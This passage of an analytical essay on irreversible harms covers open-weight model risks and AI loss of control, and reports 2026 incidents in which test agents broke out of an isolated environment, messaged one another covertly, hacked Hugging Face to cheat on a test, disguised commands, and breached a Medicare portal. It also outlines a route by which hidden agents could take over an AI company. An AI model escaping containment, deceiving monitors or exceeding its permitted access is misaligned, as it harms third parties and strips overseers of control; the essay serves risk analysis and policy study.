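The larger gap on private tests suggests that public ones overstate open models' abilities, perhaps because some of the questions end up in the training data. Better defences against distillation could also widen the gap again, if distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed it. According to Reuters, an unnamed US official said Washington believes it is, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

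If open models are six months behind, a thief who steals a new model has about six months in which few others have anything similar. The theft is still irreversible, but it matters much less once similar models are public. This assumes that someone will publish an equally capable model, which wouldn't happen if a capability were so dangerous that every developer kept it private.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first demonstration and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*. She argues that society should use this time to prepare for the capability, because trying to stop it from spreading is less realistic and more authoritarian. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also recommends preparation, which it defines as reducing the harm expected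 from a capability once it has spread to a given extent.

Suppose a closed model becomes able to break into a common type of hospital computer in January, and an open model becomes able to do the same in July. Hospitals that need four months to replace the computers can finish in time, but those that need a year will be exposed for six months. If someone steals the closed model in February, hospitals have only a month before the thief can use it against them, so even the faster ones are exposed for three months.

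Defences often take longer than six months to put in place. The new US rules on screening DNA orders will take effect 11 months after the White House announced them, and most of the flaws listed in Anthropic's public ledger were still not marked as fixed seven months after the company began sharing Mythos Preview.

Defenders also need to know that a buffer has begun. Anthropic revealed in August that it had an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the theft of this model would be extremely bad. Someone who stole an undisclosed model could use it before anyone outside the company had started to prepare.

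A developer that discovers its model weights have been stolen can use its own copy of the model to look for the software flaws that the thief is likely to find, and warn the maintainers. It can also give security teams early access and ask cloud companies to watch for anyone running the stolen weights. These measures would do more against hacking than against biological weapons, because a software company can send out a fix much faster than a country can stockpile respirators.

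### The case for publishing weights

Open release has large benefits, and some of them come from the same loss of control that creates the danger. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient records to the developer, though NTIA notes that this also makes misuse harder to monitor. Users can adapt the model to their needs, and researchers can examine it directly. The developer cannot withdraw the model or raise its price, which matters to a business that depends on it.

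Preventing the spread of weights would also be difficult. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute compares this to controlling nuclear weapons, which took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those controls were enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. Weights are much easier to copy. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, but they have many legitimate uses, and models that need fewer of them keep appearing.

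The usual test for an open release is its *marginal risk*, meaning how much it adds to what people could already do with the internet, existing software and other models. In its 2024 report on open weights, NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time and recommended that the government keep monitoring the risks. The laboratory trial with novices showed no clear benefit from AI, though current models may help more than those tested.

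The evidence of hacking risk from open-weight models has become stronger. Firefox's developers publish the code for security fixes before users receive the update. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser for about $1,000 each. Z.ai cannot withdraw the model from people who have already downloaded it, but Firefox's developers can reduce the danger by sending out fixes sooner.

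These attacks show what the model can do, but not how much risk it adds, because a skilled attacker might have managed the same thing without AI or with an earlier model. To measure this marginal risk, researchers would have to give the same task to people with and without GLM-5.3 and compare the results.

Marginal risk can also be misleading when releases are permanent. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious attack is 1%, and each new open model raises it by a tenth of its current value. Each release adds little to the existing risk, but after ten releases the chance is about 2.6%. Withdrawing the models can't reverse the increase, though better defences could still reduce the risk.

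OpenAI's rules allow it to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It may do so only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and OpenAI remains more protective than the competitor. It must also announce the change.

A developer can host a model first and publish the weights later, but it cannot do the reverse. By hosting the model for six months, the developer can learn how people try to misuse it and give defenders time to prepare. It still has to test separately what people could do after removing the safeguards. OpenAI's rules require a fresh assessment if releasing the weights would make the earlier one out of date, and suggest testing versions of the model that have been trained further. During the delay, a user such as the hospital would have to wait six months or send its patient records to someone else's computers.

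## When does loss of control of an AI system stop being correctable?

An AI system that acts against its operators' wishes is still correctable if people can find it, stop it and change it. They lose control permanently only if the system can keep preventing any one of these. No known system has done that. But in July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's computers, and OpenAI took nine days to realise that its own agents were responsible.

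### Four degrees of lost control

Suppose a hotel chain tells an AI agent to cut its computing costs, and the agent starts deleting booking records to save space.

| Degree | What happens | Detection | Containment | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped action | An engineer sees the deletions within minutes | Someone is watching, or an alarm works | Switch off the agent | Restore the records from a backup |
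| Unnoticed activity | The agent deletes records every night for six weeks | Someone has to investigate a problem that nobody suspects | Switch off the agent and close any access it has gained | Restore whatever the backups still hold |
| Out of reach | The agent copies itself to rented computers abroad | Investigators have to find every copy | Get the computers' owners to shut them down | Repair the damage, perhaps repeatedly if a copy survives |
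| Resists correction | Copies replace any that people delete, and control the monitoring software | The reports that people rely on may be false | Cut off the networks, computers or power that the copies need | Rebuild from systems that the copies never reached, if there are any |

While the agent runs only on the hotel's own computers, the hotel can stop it by switching them off, however late it notices. Once a copy runs elsewhere, the hotel cannot switch it off, just as the owner of stolen model weights cannot delete the thief's copy. Unlike stolen weights, the agent's copy can also look for new hosts by itself.

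If the surviving copies of an AI system triple every week, investigators have to delete more than two-thirds of them each week to make the total shrink. Similarly, an outbreak with an R₀ of 3 shrinks only if health workers prevent more than two-thirds of transmissions. Unlike a virus, an AI system might notice which copies people delete and hide the others better.

A system that resists correction can also change every term in the recovery condition, D + C < W. It can lengthen the detection time (D) by hiding, lengthen the containment time (C) by moving, and shorten the recovery window (W) by damaging backups. Human intruders do all of this too, but none has been able to do it to every responder at once.

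Experts disagree about which degrees count as loss of control. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as quoted by Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, reserves the term for systems outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The EU's code for AI developers doesn't require control to be hard to regain. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, propose three categories:

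- *Deviation* causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

One classification combines how bad an event is with how hard it is to stop. Its chart of 12 scenarios from the literature uses economic impact as a stand-in for both. A system that did little damage would therefore look easy to stop, even if nobody could remove it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has a five-level scale, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work.

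### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards turned off, in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. The agents concluded that Hugging Face might hold material that would help them cheat on the test and, without any person telling them to, broke in to get it.

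OpenAI later published a technical report with the main dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–13 May | During training, one agent tries and fails to reach the internet, and others start leaving one another messages |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet, and around this time an internal team notices some of the forbidden activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, but the staff on call advise that the test can continue |
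| 5 July | After another alarm, staff find that agents have taken over an internal service, and they shut it down |
| 7–8 July | Tests resume, and a day later agents reach the internet by a different route |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| 19–20 July | A further alarm leads OpenAI to discover its own agents' role |
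| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI saw parts of the problem long before it understood them. People inside the company had noticed agents on the internet by 26 May, but it did not stop the tests until 55 days after that date. Even in early July, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realise that the agents were communicating on a large scale. Stopping the test on 27 June would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face two weeks later.

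Once the agents could run commands on one Hugging Face machine, they took less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access to several groups of machines. A security team that reviewed its alarms once a day could have missed the whole expansion. Most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), but they could try so many that a low success rate was enough.

Two companies had to contain the incident separately. Hugging Face stopped the activity on its own systems, but the agents kept running at OpenAI. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found material left over from the earlier break-ins at OpenAI and used it to regain administrator access there. OpenAI then removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and began rebuilding the affected systems. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work with the model family mainly responsible, but it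 found and shut down one more version six days later.

OpenAI could end the incident because the agents never copied their own weights off its computers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the models ran on OpenAI's computers throughout. The agents used several outside accounts, for example to store data, but could not have continued without OpenAI's hardware. The incident therefore falls under the second degree in the table, unnoticed activity.

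Hugging Face could replace its stolen passwords and keys but could not take back the data. The agents copied four private collections of code, and Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* reports that they also accessed five customer datasets. The agents posted some private data on public pages, where outsiders may have copied it, though they had encrypted at least one of the files. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered its public models or software.

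The models themselves may also retain less visible effects. OpenAI reports that it trained the model behind the July messages during the weeks when other agents were already exchanging messages and reaching the internet. If the model learned to do the same in training, closing the original route to the internet would not have removed that tendency from its weights. OpenAI stopped all training and use of this model and the models derived from it on 25 July.

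### The Medicare portal

A second OpenAI incident did less damage, but the victim took much longer to learn of it. On 19 June an agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

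OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. It waited until 10 September to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, and then emailed an inbox for tips from the public. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

The detection time was therefore at most 54 days for OpenAI but 84 for the agency. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, deleted anything or kept its access, so by September there was no agent left to contain. But anyone else who found the weakness in the portal could have used it during those 84 days. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that officials were furious about the delay.

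American law would not have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack. California and New York require companies to report critical safety incidents only if they risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). These thresholds exclude most of the incidents that people could learn from with little harm done.

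### The UN panel's brief

In September the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, published a brief on the Hugging Face incident. The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In an accompanying statement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio named three conditions that could lead to loss of control: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory.

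The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, but it refused to treat that uncertainty as reassuring. Its summary, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, notes that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones. It adds that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. The panel made no formal recommendations but discussed measures from other industries. These include legal protection for whistleblowers and a reliable way to shut down a system quickly, according to Wright (2026), in *Traditional Safety Measures are ‘Unraveling’ as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns*.

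In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery about AI. The dates support part of their criticism. OpenAI ran dangerous tests in an environment that was not properly sealed and let them continue after an alarm. The panel itself says the immediate lesson is that basic security practices were overlooked.

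Still, weak oversight does not explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face, or why they found another route to the internet a day after tests resumed. The two explanations also call for different remedies. A company can seal its test environment within weeks, but learning to train agents that don't look for a way out would take longer, and nobody yet has a reliable method.

### Plans for an emergency

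If an AI system escaped its operator's control, governments would have few tested plans for responding. The RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. OpenAI's staff faced a small version of this problem on 27 June, when they had to decide whether an odd pattern of activity justified stopping a test. The study recommends clear rules for raising the alarm and regular drills. It also warns that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it.

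Gruetzemacher divides the response into two steps. People first contain the system by denying it what it needs to operate, such as data centres, networks or power. They then have to eliminate the threat before turning everything back on. If a country reconnects its networks while a few dormant copies of the system remain, it faces the same threat again after already going through the disruption of a shutdown.

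The right containment depends on whether the system is working against the people trying to contain it. Suppose thousands of trading agents react to one another and drain a market of cash within seconds. An automatic *circuit breaker*, like those that halt trading on stock exchanges, can break the loop, and the agents won't try to get around it. A system that resists correction may try, so Gruetzemacher recommends measures that officials can escalate, from isolating a few machines to shutting down critical infrastructure.

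The stronger measures could do great harm themselves. Gruetzemacher cites RAND work by Vermeer on three worldwide options: using specialised AI against the system, shutting down the internet, and disabling electronics with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. Either of the last two would also cripple hospitals and water companies.

Officials would have to decide whether to shut down data centres while unsure whether the danger was real. Suppose a one-day shutdown of a country's data centres costs $5 billion and would prevent $100 billion of damage. The shutdown is worthwhile only if the chance of that damage is above 5%. If the shutdown costs only $1 billion because hospitals and banks have prepared to work without the data centres, the threshold falls to 1%. Preparation therefore lets officials act earlier, on weaker evidence, and reduces the harm if they are wrong.

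Gruetzemacher also proposes changes that would keep a shutdown possible. For example, power stations could have physical switches that only people on site can operate, so that no software could override them. Using these switches wouldn't require outwitting the system, though a persuasive system might deceive the people operating them.

Other researchers have studied who would take these decisions. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes building on China's existing disaster management system. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on an exercise they ran four times, in which participants acted as senior US security officials responding to an AI crisis. Exercises can reveal confusion about who is in charge, but no one has had to use any of these plans against a real system, and in July OpenAI only had to turn off its own computers.

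### Does the decisive case allow only one attempt?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that developers have to succeed on the "first critical try". When a weak system misbehaves, they can switch it off and try something else, but a sufficiently capable system could prevent them from correcting it, and Yudkowsky expects that it would kill everyone. Developers would therefore have to choose their safety methods using evidence from systems too weak to resist correction.

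Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), comparing the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe for years on the ground, but conditions in space are different, and nobody can go up and repair it.

The argument combines two claims. One is that the first failure of a system capable enough to defeat correction would be final, which is almost true by definition. The other is that lessons from weaker systems may not carry over, mainly because a system with unwanted goals might behave well for as long as people could still correct it. Its good behaviour in tests would then reveal little about what it would do later.

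The less often an untrustworthy AI system fails tests, the weaker the evidence that clean tests provide of trustworthiness. Suppose a trustworthy system passes every test, and developers think their system is equally likely to be trustworthy or to be waiting for an opportunity to escape their control. If the second kind of system fails one test in ten, 20 clean tests reduce the chance that they have built it from 50% to about 11%. If it fails only one test in a hundred, the same 20 tests reduce that chance to about 45%.

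Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that developers must get the critical case right the first time, but disputes that they can learn little beforehand. He argues that researchers can produce small versions of the failures they fear and test which methods work against them. He also expects weaker systems to cause serious trouble, or to speed up safety research, well before any system could overpower humanity in one step. He adds that training rewards models for showing what they can do, which makes them less likely to hide their abilities.

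The Institute for Security and Technology likewise expects loss of control to emerge gradually. If it does, society will get warning events and can improve its defences after each one.

But gradual failures help only if people learn the right things from them. A developer that fixes every fault it notices may be left with the faults it can't see. Christiano also concedes that nothing forces companies to solve the problem before they build more capable systems, and considers this a serious difficulty for institutions.

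### What the 2026 incidents add

The incidents support Christiano's view that failures would appear early and in forms that people can study. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the research organisation METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Anthropic disclosed that three of its models hacked into three organisations during tests, and Meta reported a similar case, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). None of these incidents is known to have caused major damage.

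In response, OpenAI restricted the model and published a long account of its mistakes. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* lists questions from Congress, an industry pledge and a bill to ban superintelligence as other responses. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If so, part of the remedy already existed, but OpenAI was not using it during tests.

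In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI misread several warnings from its own systems, and the agents found another way out after its first fix. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models had escaped from test environments before, and that the company could not patch everything a creative AI might do. This is evidence that companies can be slow to learn even from failures they have seen.

None of these cases tests Yudkowsky's second claim, because none of the systems could have prevented people from correcting it. The cases show that weaker systems fail visibly, but not whether the fixes for those failures would work on a system that had a real chance of defeating correction. Evidence that a fix made for one model still works on a much more capable one would help, provided that the more capable model had the opportunity to misbehave and believed it could get away with it.

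Ajeya Cotra was one of three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and saw more of the evidence than most commentators. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra described about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but had found a way to communicate. About 700 of them worked together on the attack. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied, an agent had made one command look like another.

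Cotra called the incident a major warning and judged it more than halfway between the cheating that researchers had seen six months earlier and an AI takeover. The agents were trying to fool an automated scoring program, not the people investigating them. Agents that set out to deceive people could leave far less evidence, so Cotra fears that society may not get another warning this clear.

Cotra describes a route that begins with agents that keep running secretly inside an AI company. They interfere with the systems meant to find them, while the company keeps building more capable models and giving them more of its work. Eventually the hidden agents control how the company develops AI, and governments have come to depend on its products. In late August, Cotra thought the most advanced agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months.

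"More than halfway" is one investigator's judgement, since there is no scale for measuring the distance. The later steps also require the agents to stay hidden for much longer than they did in July, through audits and hardware changes, from people who now know what to look for. Cotra's forecast for the first step is more specific, but it will be hard to check, because finding nothing could mean either that there are no hidden agents or that they hid well enough. If a company does find a hidden group, that would show that Cotra was right about the agents' abilities, but also that people could still catch them.

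## Which features make a harm single-shot?

A harm can be permanent without being single-shot. In 1977 two airliners collided on a runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. Investigators found that one captain had begun his takeoff without clearance, after an ambiguous exchange with the control tower. Aviation authorities then standardised the phrases that crews and controllers use for takeoff, which made the same misunderstanding less likely.

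What matters is whether society can still apply the lesson to a second attempt, and three questions test for this:

1. Does anyone remain who could work out what went wrong?
2. Do they have the means and the freedom to act on it?
3. Is anything left that the lesson would protect?

A harm is single-shot if the answer to any of these three questions is no. After the Tenerife runway collision, all three answers were yes. Investigators had survivors' accounts and cockpit recordings, the authorities could change the rules, and thousands of aircraft took off the next day.

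Whether a harm is single-shot depends on who would need a second attempt. The crash was single-shot for the passengers who died, but not for aviation. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom separates how many people a risk affects from whether they could recover or cope. He calls a risk *terminal* if it would destroy or permanently cripple those it affects, and *endurable* otherwise. Genocide is terminal for the people who suffer it, even though humanity survives.

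The three questions are about whether people could learn, which is different from whether they do. In Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord says that trial and error works only while people can still feel the sting of the last failure. The 1918 influenza left plenty of people able to prepare for another pandemic, but a century later many governments were still not ready for COVID-19. They wasted a second attempt that a single-shot harm would not have left them.

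### Is any one feature enough?

Eight features of a harm might each seem to rule out a second attempt, but none is enough alone.

A harm that spreads without further effort from the attacker can outgrow any response, but it can also be stopped, as health workers stopped SARS. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) call risks that grow in many moderate steps *cascading*. They expect these risks to give people more chances to respond than a sudden disaster would, because much of the damage comes after the first chance to act.

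The damage may be complete before anyone detects it, as when a thief copies a company's customer records unnoticed. The company is then too late to stop that theft, but it can still protect next year's customers.

When nobody can recall the copies of a model, as with the leaked LLaMA models, part of the harm cannot be undone, whatever people learn from the leak. The leak would have left no chance to recover only if a single use of a copy could have destroyed society, and LLaMA was far too weak for that.

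If a dead author's letters burn in a publisher's warehouse, they can't be replaced, but other archives can learn from the fire and install sprinklers. An irreplaceable loss prevents a second attempt only if nothing similar remains to protect, or if people needed what they lost in order to try again.

A harm can also damage the people or institutions that would respond to it. The Tenerife collision shows that this can happen by accident. A bomb at another airport had forced controllers to divert flights to Tenerife, including the two airliners that collided. The diverted planes crowded the taxiways, so some planes had to taxi along the runway. As Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out, one disaster had disabled a safeguard against another. Aviation could still learn from the collision because most of the industry was undamaged, and the loss of responders is permanent only if nobody elsewhere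 can replace them.

An opponent who adapts can make each lesson defenders learn obsolete. When a bank blocks one kind of scam, fraudsters switch to another, but the bank can try again the next day. Adaptation is more dangerous when the opponent seeks out whatever has survived. A pandemic might miss submarine crews and isolated communities, but someone deliberately trying to kill everyone could work out in advance where people would hide.

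Recovery depends on how many places fail at once and how badly each one fails. If every place fails together, no unaffected place is left to help the others. COVID-19 reached nearly every country within months, so countries competed for the same masks and ventilators. But most doctors, factories and governments kept working, and countries could recover without help from an unaffected one.

Finally, there may be no warning events. Ord told Fitch in an interview that estimating a risk of about 1% might require 1,000 trials and at least ten failures, but a single-shot harm ends the trials at the first failure. A run of successes can also encourage people to take more risks. In an economic model by Pitsuwan, each generation that experiments with a dangerous technology and avoids catastrophe encourages the next to experiment further. But a lack of warning does not by itself prevent people from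 responding afterwards. AIDS began spreading before doctors knew the disease existed, and they still learned to treat and prevent it.

Warning events also help only if people hear of them and act. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) describes how the captain of a Soviet submarine ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis. The political officer agreed, which would have been enough on most submarines, but the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board and refused. The public learned of this only decades later. Even known warnings may achieve little. According to *Learning from Incidents* (Cooke, 2003), many disasters have followed smaller incidents that organisations ignored.

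### Do two conditions explain it?

A simpler proposal is that only two conditions matter. The first is that the recovery window closes before the response arrives, and the second is that no capable responder or unaffected reserve remains afterwards. A reserve is anything the harm has not reached that people can rebuild from, such as the one copy of Maersk's login directory that survived in Ghana.

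The first condition is not enough to make a harm single-shot. The recovery window had closed for the stolen customer records and for the passengers at Tenerife, but other people could still learn from what happened. The second condition separates single-shot harms from these cases. The two conditions overlap, because if no capable responder will ever exist again, no response can arrive in time.

Losing either the responders or the reserve is enough to make a harm single-shot if nobody can replace what was lost. For example, a company restoring its records needs both a backup and engineers who know how to use it. Usually, whichever remains helps people replace the other. Engineers without a backup can re-enter the records from paper invoices, and a company that still has its backup can hire new engineers to restore it.

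Three difficult cases show how broadly the conditions have to apply.

In the first, a totalitarian government takes permanent control of the whole world. Doctors, engineers and historians are still alive, and many of them know what went wrong, but the government prevents them from acting. Responders therefore count as "capable" only if they are free to act.

In the second case, mirror bacteria become established in soil and water everywhere. Some scientists might survive in buildings with filtered air and know exactly which experiment caused the disaster, but a ban on repeating it would protect nothing because the bacteria are already outside. The missing reserve is an uncontaminated environment, so "reserve" has to mean more than spare people and equipment for the two conditions to cover this case.

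The third case is slow. Bostrom includes futures in which civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things people value. Recovery might remain possible for centuries without anyone attempting it. A harm that takes centuries can therefore still be single-shot, if it becomes irreversible before the response is complete.

The number of features a harm has is a poor guide to whether it is single-shot. COVID-19 had three of the eight features. It spread by itself, struck almost everywhere and killed people, who cannot be replaced, yet society recovered.

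Two combinations of features seem to be enough to make a harm single-shot. The first is failure everywhere together with lasting damage to the responders in each place. A harm that spreads without further effort can produce this, as can many simultaneous attacks. Both conditions matter because a large region that escapes can study what happened and send help, and if the responders mostly survive, the disaster resembles COVID-19.

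The other combination is a cause that nobody can recall and that keeps destroying something irreplaceable everywhere. Mirror bacteria might do this without disabling every responder. Stolen weights do not, because they cause no further harm until someone runs them. An AI system that permanently prevented people from correcting it could fit both combinations, since its copies would keep working against anyone who tried to remove them.

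### How researchers classify global catastrophes

Researchers who study global catastrophes have reached similar distinctions. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe three layers of defence against human extinction. *Prevention* stops a catastrophe from starting, *response* keeps it from becoming global, and *resilience* allows humanity to survive a global catastrophe and eventually recover. The probability of extinction from a given risk is

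p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that the risk gets past prevention, g is the chance that it then gets past response, and e is the chance that it then gets past resilience.

If each of the three chances is 10%, p is 0.1%, and halving any one of them also halves p. They therefore recommend asking which chance people can halve most often for the same money. It may be nearly impossible to respond once a large asteroid has hit the Earth, so money for that risk should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food.

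Their formula also shows why damage to responders matters so much. If the event that overwhelms the response also destroys food stores and scatters the people who would have rebuilt, the chance that it gets past resilience might be 50% instead of 10%, which would raise p from 0.1% to 0.5%. An analyst who estimated resilience from smaller disasters, in which the stores survived, would understate the risk by a factor of five.

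The two conditions match the last two layers fairly well. The recovery window closes when the response fails, and losing every responder or reserve is a failure of resilience. But the formula covers only extinction, while a global dictatorship could be single-shot without killing everyone.

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) instead classifies a catastrophe by which critical system fails, how the failure spreads around the world, and why people fail to prevent or limit it. In its asteroid example, people lack the technology to deflect the asteroid, dust spreads through the atmosphere, and the food system fails for lack of sunlight. The paper counts both a computer worm and a biological virus as *replicators*, and each spreads much further when it can use a network that people built, such as the internet or air travel.

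Avin and colleagues' scheme is good for finding reserves that would help in several disasters. Ways of producing food without sunlight, for example, could save people after an asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption or a nuclear war. The scheme is less useful for identifying single-shot harms, because none of its three parts covers whether survivors could recover. Avin and colleagues do recognise the problem, and consider ordinary disaster response, such as recovery and compensation, inadequate where there is "limited reaction time and no second chance".

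The best-known definitions of existential risk depend on whether recovery is possible. Bostrom defines it as a risk where a bad outcome would annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Ord defines it as a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or a permanent dystopia. Both conclude that humanity can't manage such risks by trial and error.

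Any existential catastrophe is single-shot for humanity, almost by definition, but a single-shot harm may not be an existential catastrophe. For example, if mirror bacteria spread everywhere, humanity would have lost its only chance to keep them out of nature. Yet it might keep most of its potential if people eventually built a flourishing civilisation under filtered domes.

Permanence is also hard to confirm. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that someone living just after a global dictatorship took power could not be certain it would last. If a catastrophe has to be permanent to count, nobody can be sure at the time whether one has happened. Greaves leans towards a definition based on how much expected value an event destroys. "Single-shot" needs similar treatment because it is a fallible forecast about what people will be able to do afterwards.

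A wrong forecast does harm in either direction. Wiener (2016), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, argues that the strongest reason for precaution against rare catastrophes is that people cannot learn from experience, not that the risks are uncertain. He also warns that precautions against one catastrophe can increase the risk of another. Ord told Fitch that institutions that can never allow a failure might overreach and reduce humanity's potential in a different way. Treating an ordinary harm as single-shot would risk that overreach needlessly.

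### The six harms compared

The table gives a typical case and an extreme case for each harm. Rows marked "data" are based mostly on records of real events, and rows marked "argument" are based mainly on reasoning about events that have not happened.

| Case | Detection | Containment | Repair | Features present | Single-shot for society? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fraud:** one bank transfer scam | Hours to weeks | Works if banks freeze the money before it moves on | Banks may refund the victim | Late detection, adapting opponent | No | Data |
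| **Fraud:** volume overwhelms a payment system | Days, as claims pile up | Banks delay unusual payments | New funds and staff, at high cost | Damaged responders, adapting opponent | No | Argument |
| **Misinformation:** one false post | Often hours | Partial, after most people have seen it | Corrections reduce false belief | Late detection, copies remain | No | Data |
| **Misinformation:** general collapse of trust | Perhaps years | Unclear | Slow, if people can rebuild trust | Late detection, damaged responders, everywhere at once | Probably not | Argument |
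| **Cyber intrusion:** one organisation | Usually days to months | Staff isolate machines and remove access | Backups restore files, but not secrecy | Late detection, copies of stolen data, adapting opponent | No | Data |
| **Cyber intrusion:** many essential services at once | Minutes | Too slow for the first systems hit | Possible over years, except for deaths | Spreads by itself, damaged responders, irreplaceable loss, everywhere at once | Probably not | Argument, with NotPetya as a partial precedent |
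| **Pandemic:** similar to COVID-19 | Weeks | May fail | Society recovers, but the dead do not | Spreads by itself, irreplaceable loss, everywhere at once | No | Data from natural outbreaks |
| **Pandemic:** mirror bacteria in the environment | Possibly after wide spread | No known method across a continent | No known method | Spreads by itself, late detection, no recall, irreplaceable loss, damaged responders, everywhere at once, no warning events | Yes, if the predictions are right | Argument |
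| **Model weights:** similar models soon become public | Perhaps never | Nobody can recall copies, but hardware limits their use | The thief's advantage fades within months | Late detection, copies remain | No | Data on the delay, argument on the rest |
| **Model weights:** uniquely dangerous model | Perhaps never | As above, against a determined user | Depends on how someone uses it | Late detection, copies remain, adapting opponent | Not by itself | Argument |
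| **Loss of control:** agents still on their developer's computers | Days to weeks | The developer shuts them down | New passwords and rebuilt systems, but no recall of copied data | Late detection, copied data | No | Data from a few incidents |
| **Loss of control:** system permanently defeats correction | Reports may be false | None that lasts | None that lasts | Adapting opponent, copies remain, damaged responders, everywhere at once | Yes | Argument |

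The table's entries for a typical pandemic come from natural outbreaks, because there is no record of an engineered pandemic on that scale. This makes it the least representative case in the table. A deliberate release could be harder to contain, but society would still have a second attempt unless repeated attacks disabled responders faster than others could replace them.

The theft of a uniquely dangerous model becomes final for society only if the thief uses the model to cause a single-shot harm, such as the release of an organism that nobody can contain. This holds even though nobody can undo the theft and no other developer may ever publish a similar model. Until the thief causes such a harm, defenders can still prepare, though prevention may no longer be easy.

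A cyberattack on many essential services could kill a great many people, and it has four of the eight features. It is probably not single-shot, because printed manuals, disconnected machines and most engineers would survive, and engineers know how to rebuild a network from nothing. That judgment would change if the outage lasted so long that the people needed for repairs died or had to spend their days finding food. Nobody has good evidence of how long that would take in a modern city.

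A collapse of trust is one of the least certain entries, because it damages people's means of learning from the harm. If citizens believe no newspaper, court or scientist, they may never agree on what went wrong, which makes the answer to the first of the three questions doubtful. But people can rebuild trust in small steps, starting with neighbours and local institutions whose claims they can check for themselves.

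The "yes" for loss of control is true almost by definition, since nobody can correct a system that permanently defeats correction. It is still unclear whether such a system will exist, and whether people will learn enough from earlier failures to prevent it. In 2020 Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classified an AI agent that kills people to protect its goals as an *unseen* risk, one whose creators do not know of the danger, because no known machine learning method could produce such behaviour. After the incidents of July 2026, developers can no longer claim not to know of the danger, so the same scheme would now class the risk as a possible *accident*, meaning a harm that people foresee but do not intend. The row therefore does not list an absence of warning events.

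Both "yes" entries depend on argument rather than data, and better records will not change this, because a society that had suffered a single-shot harm could not collect statistics and use them to prevent the next one.

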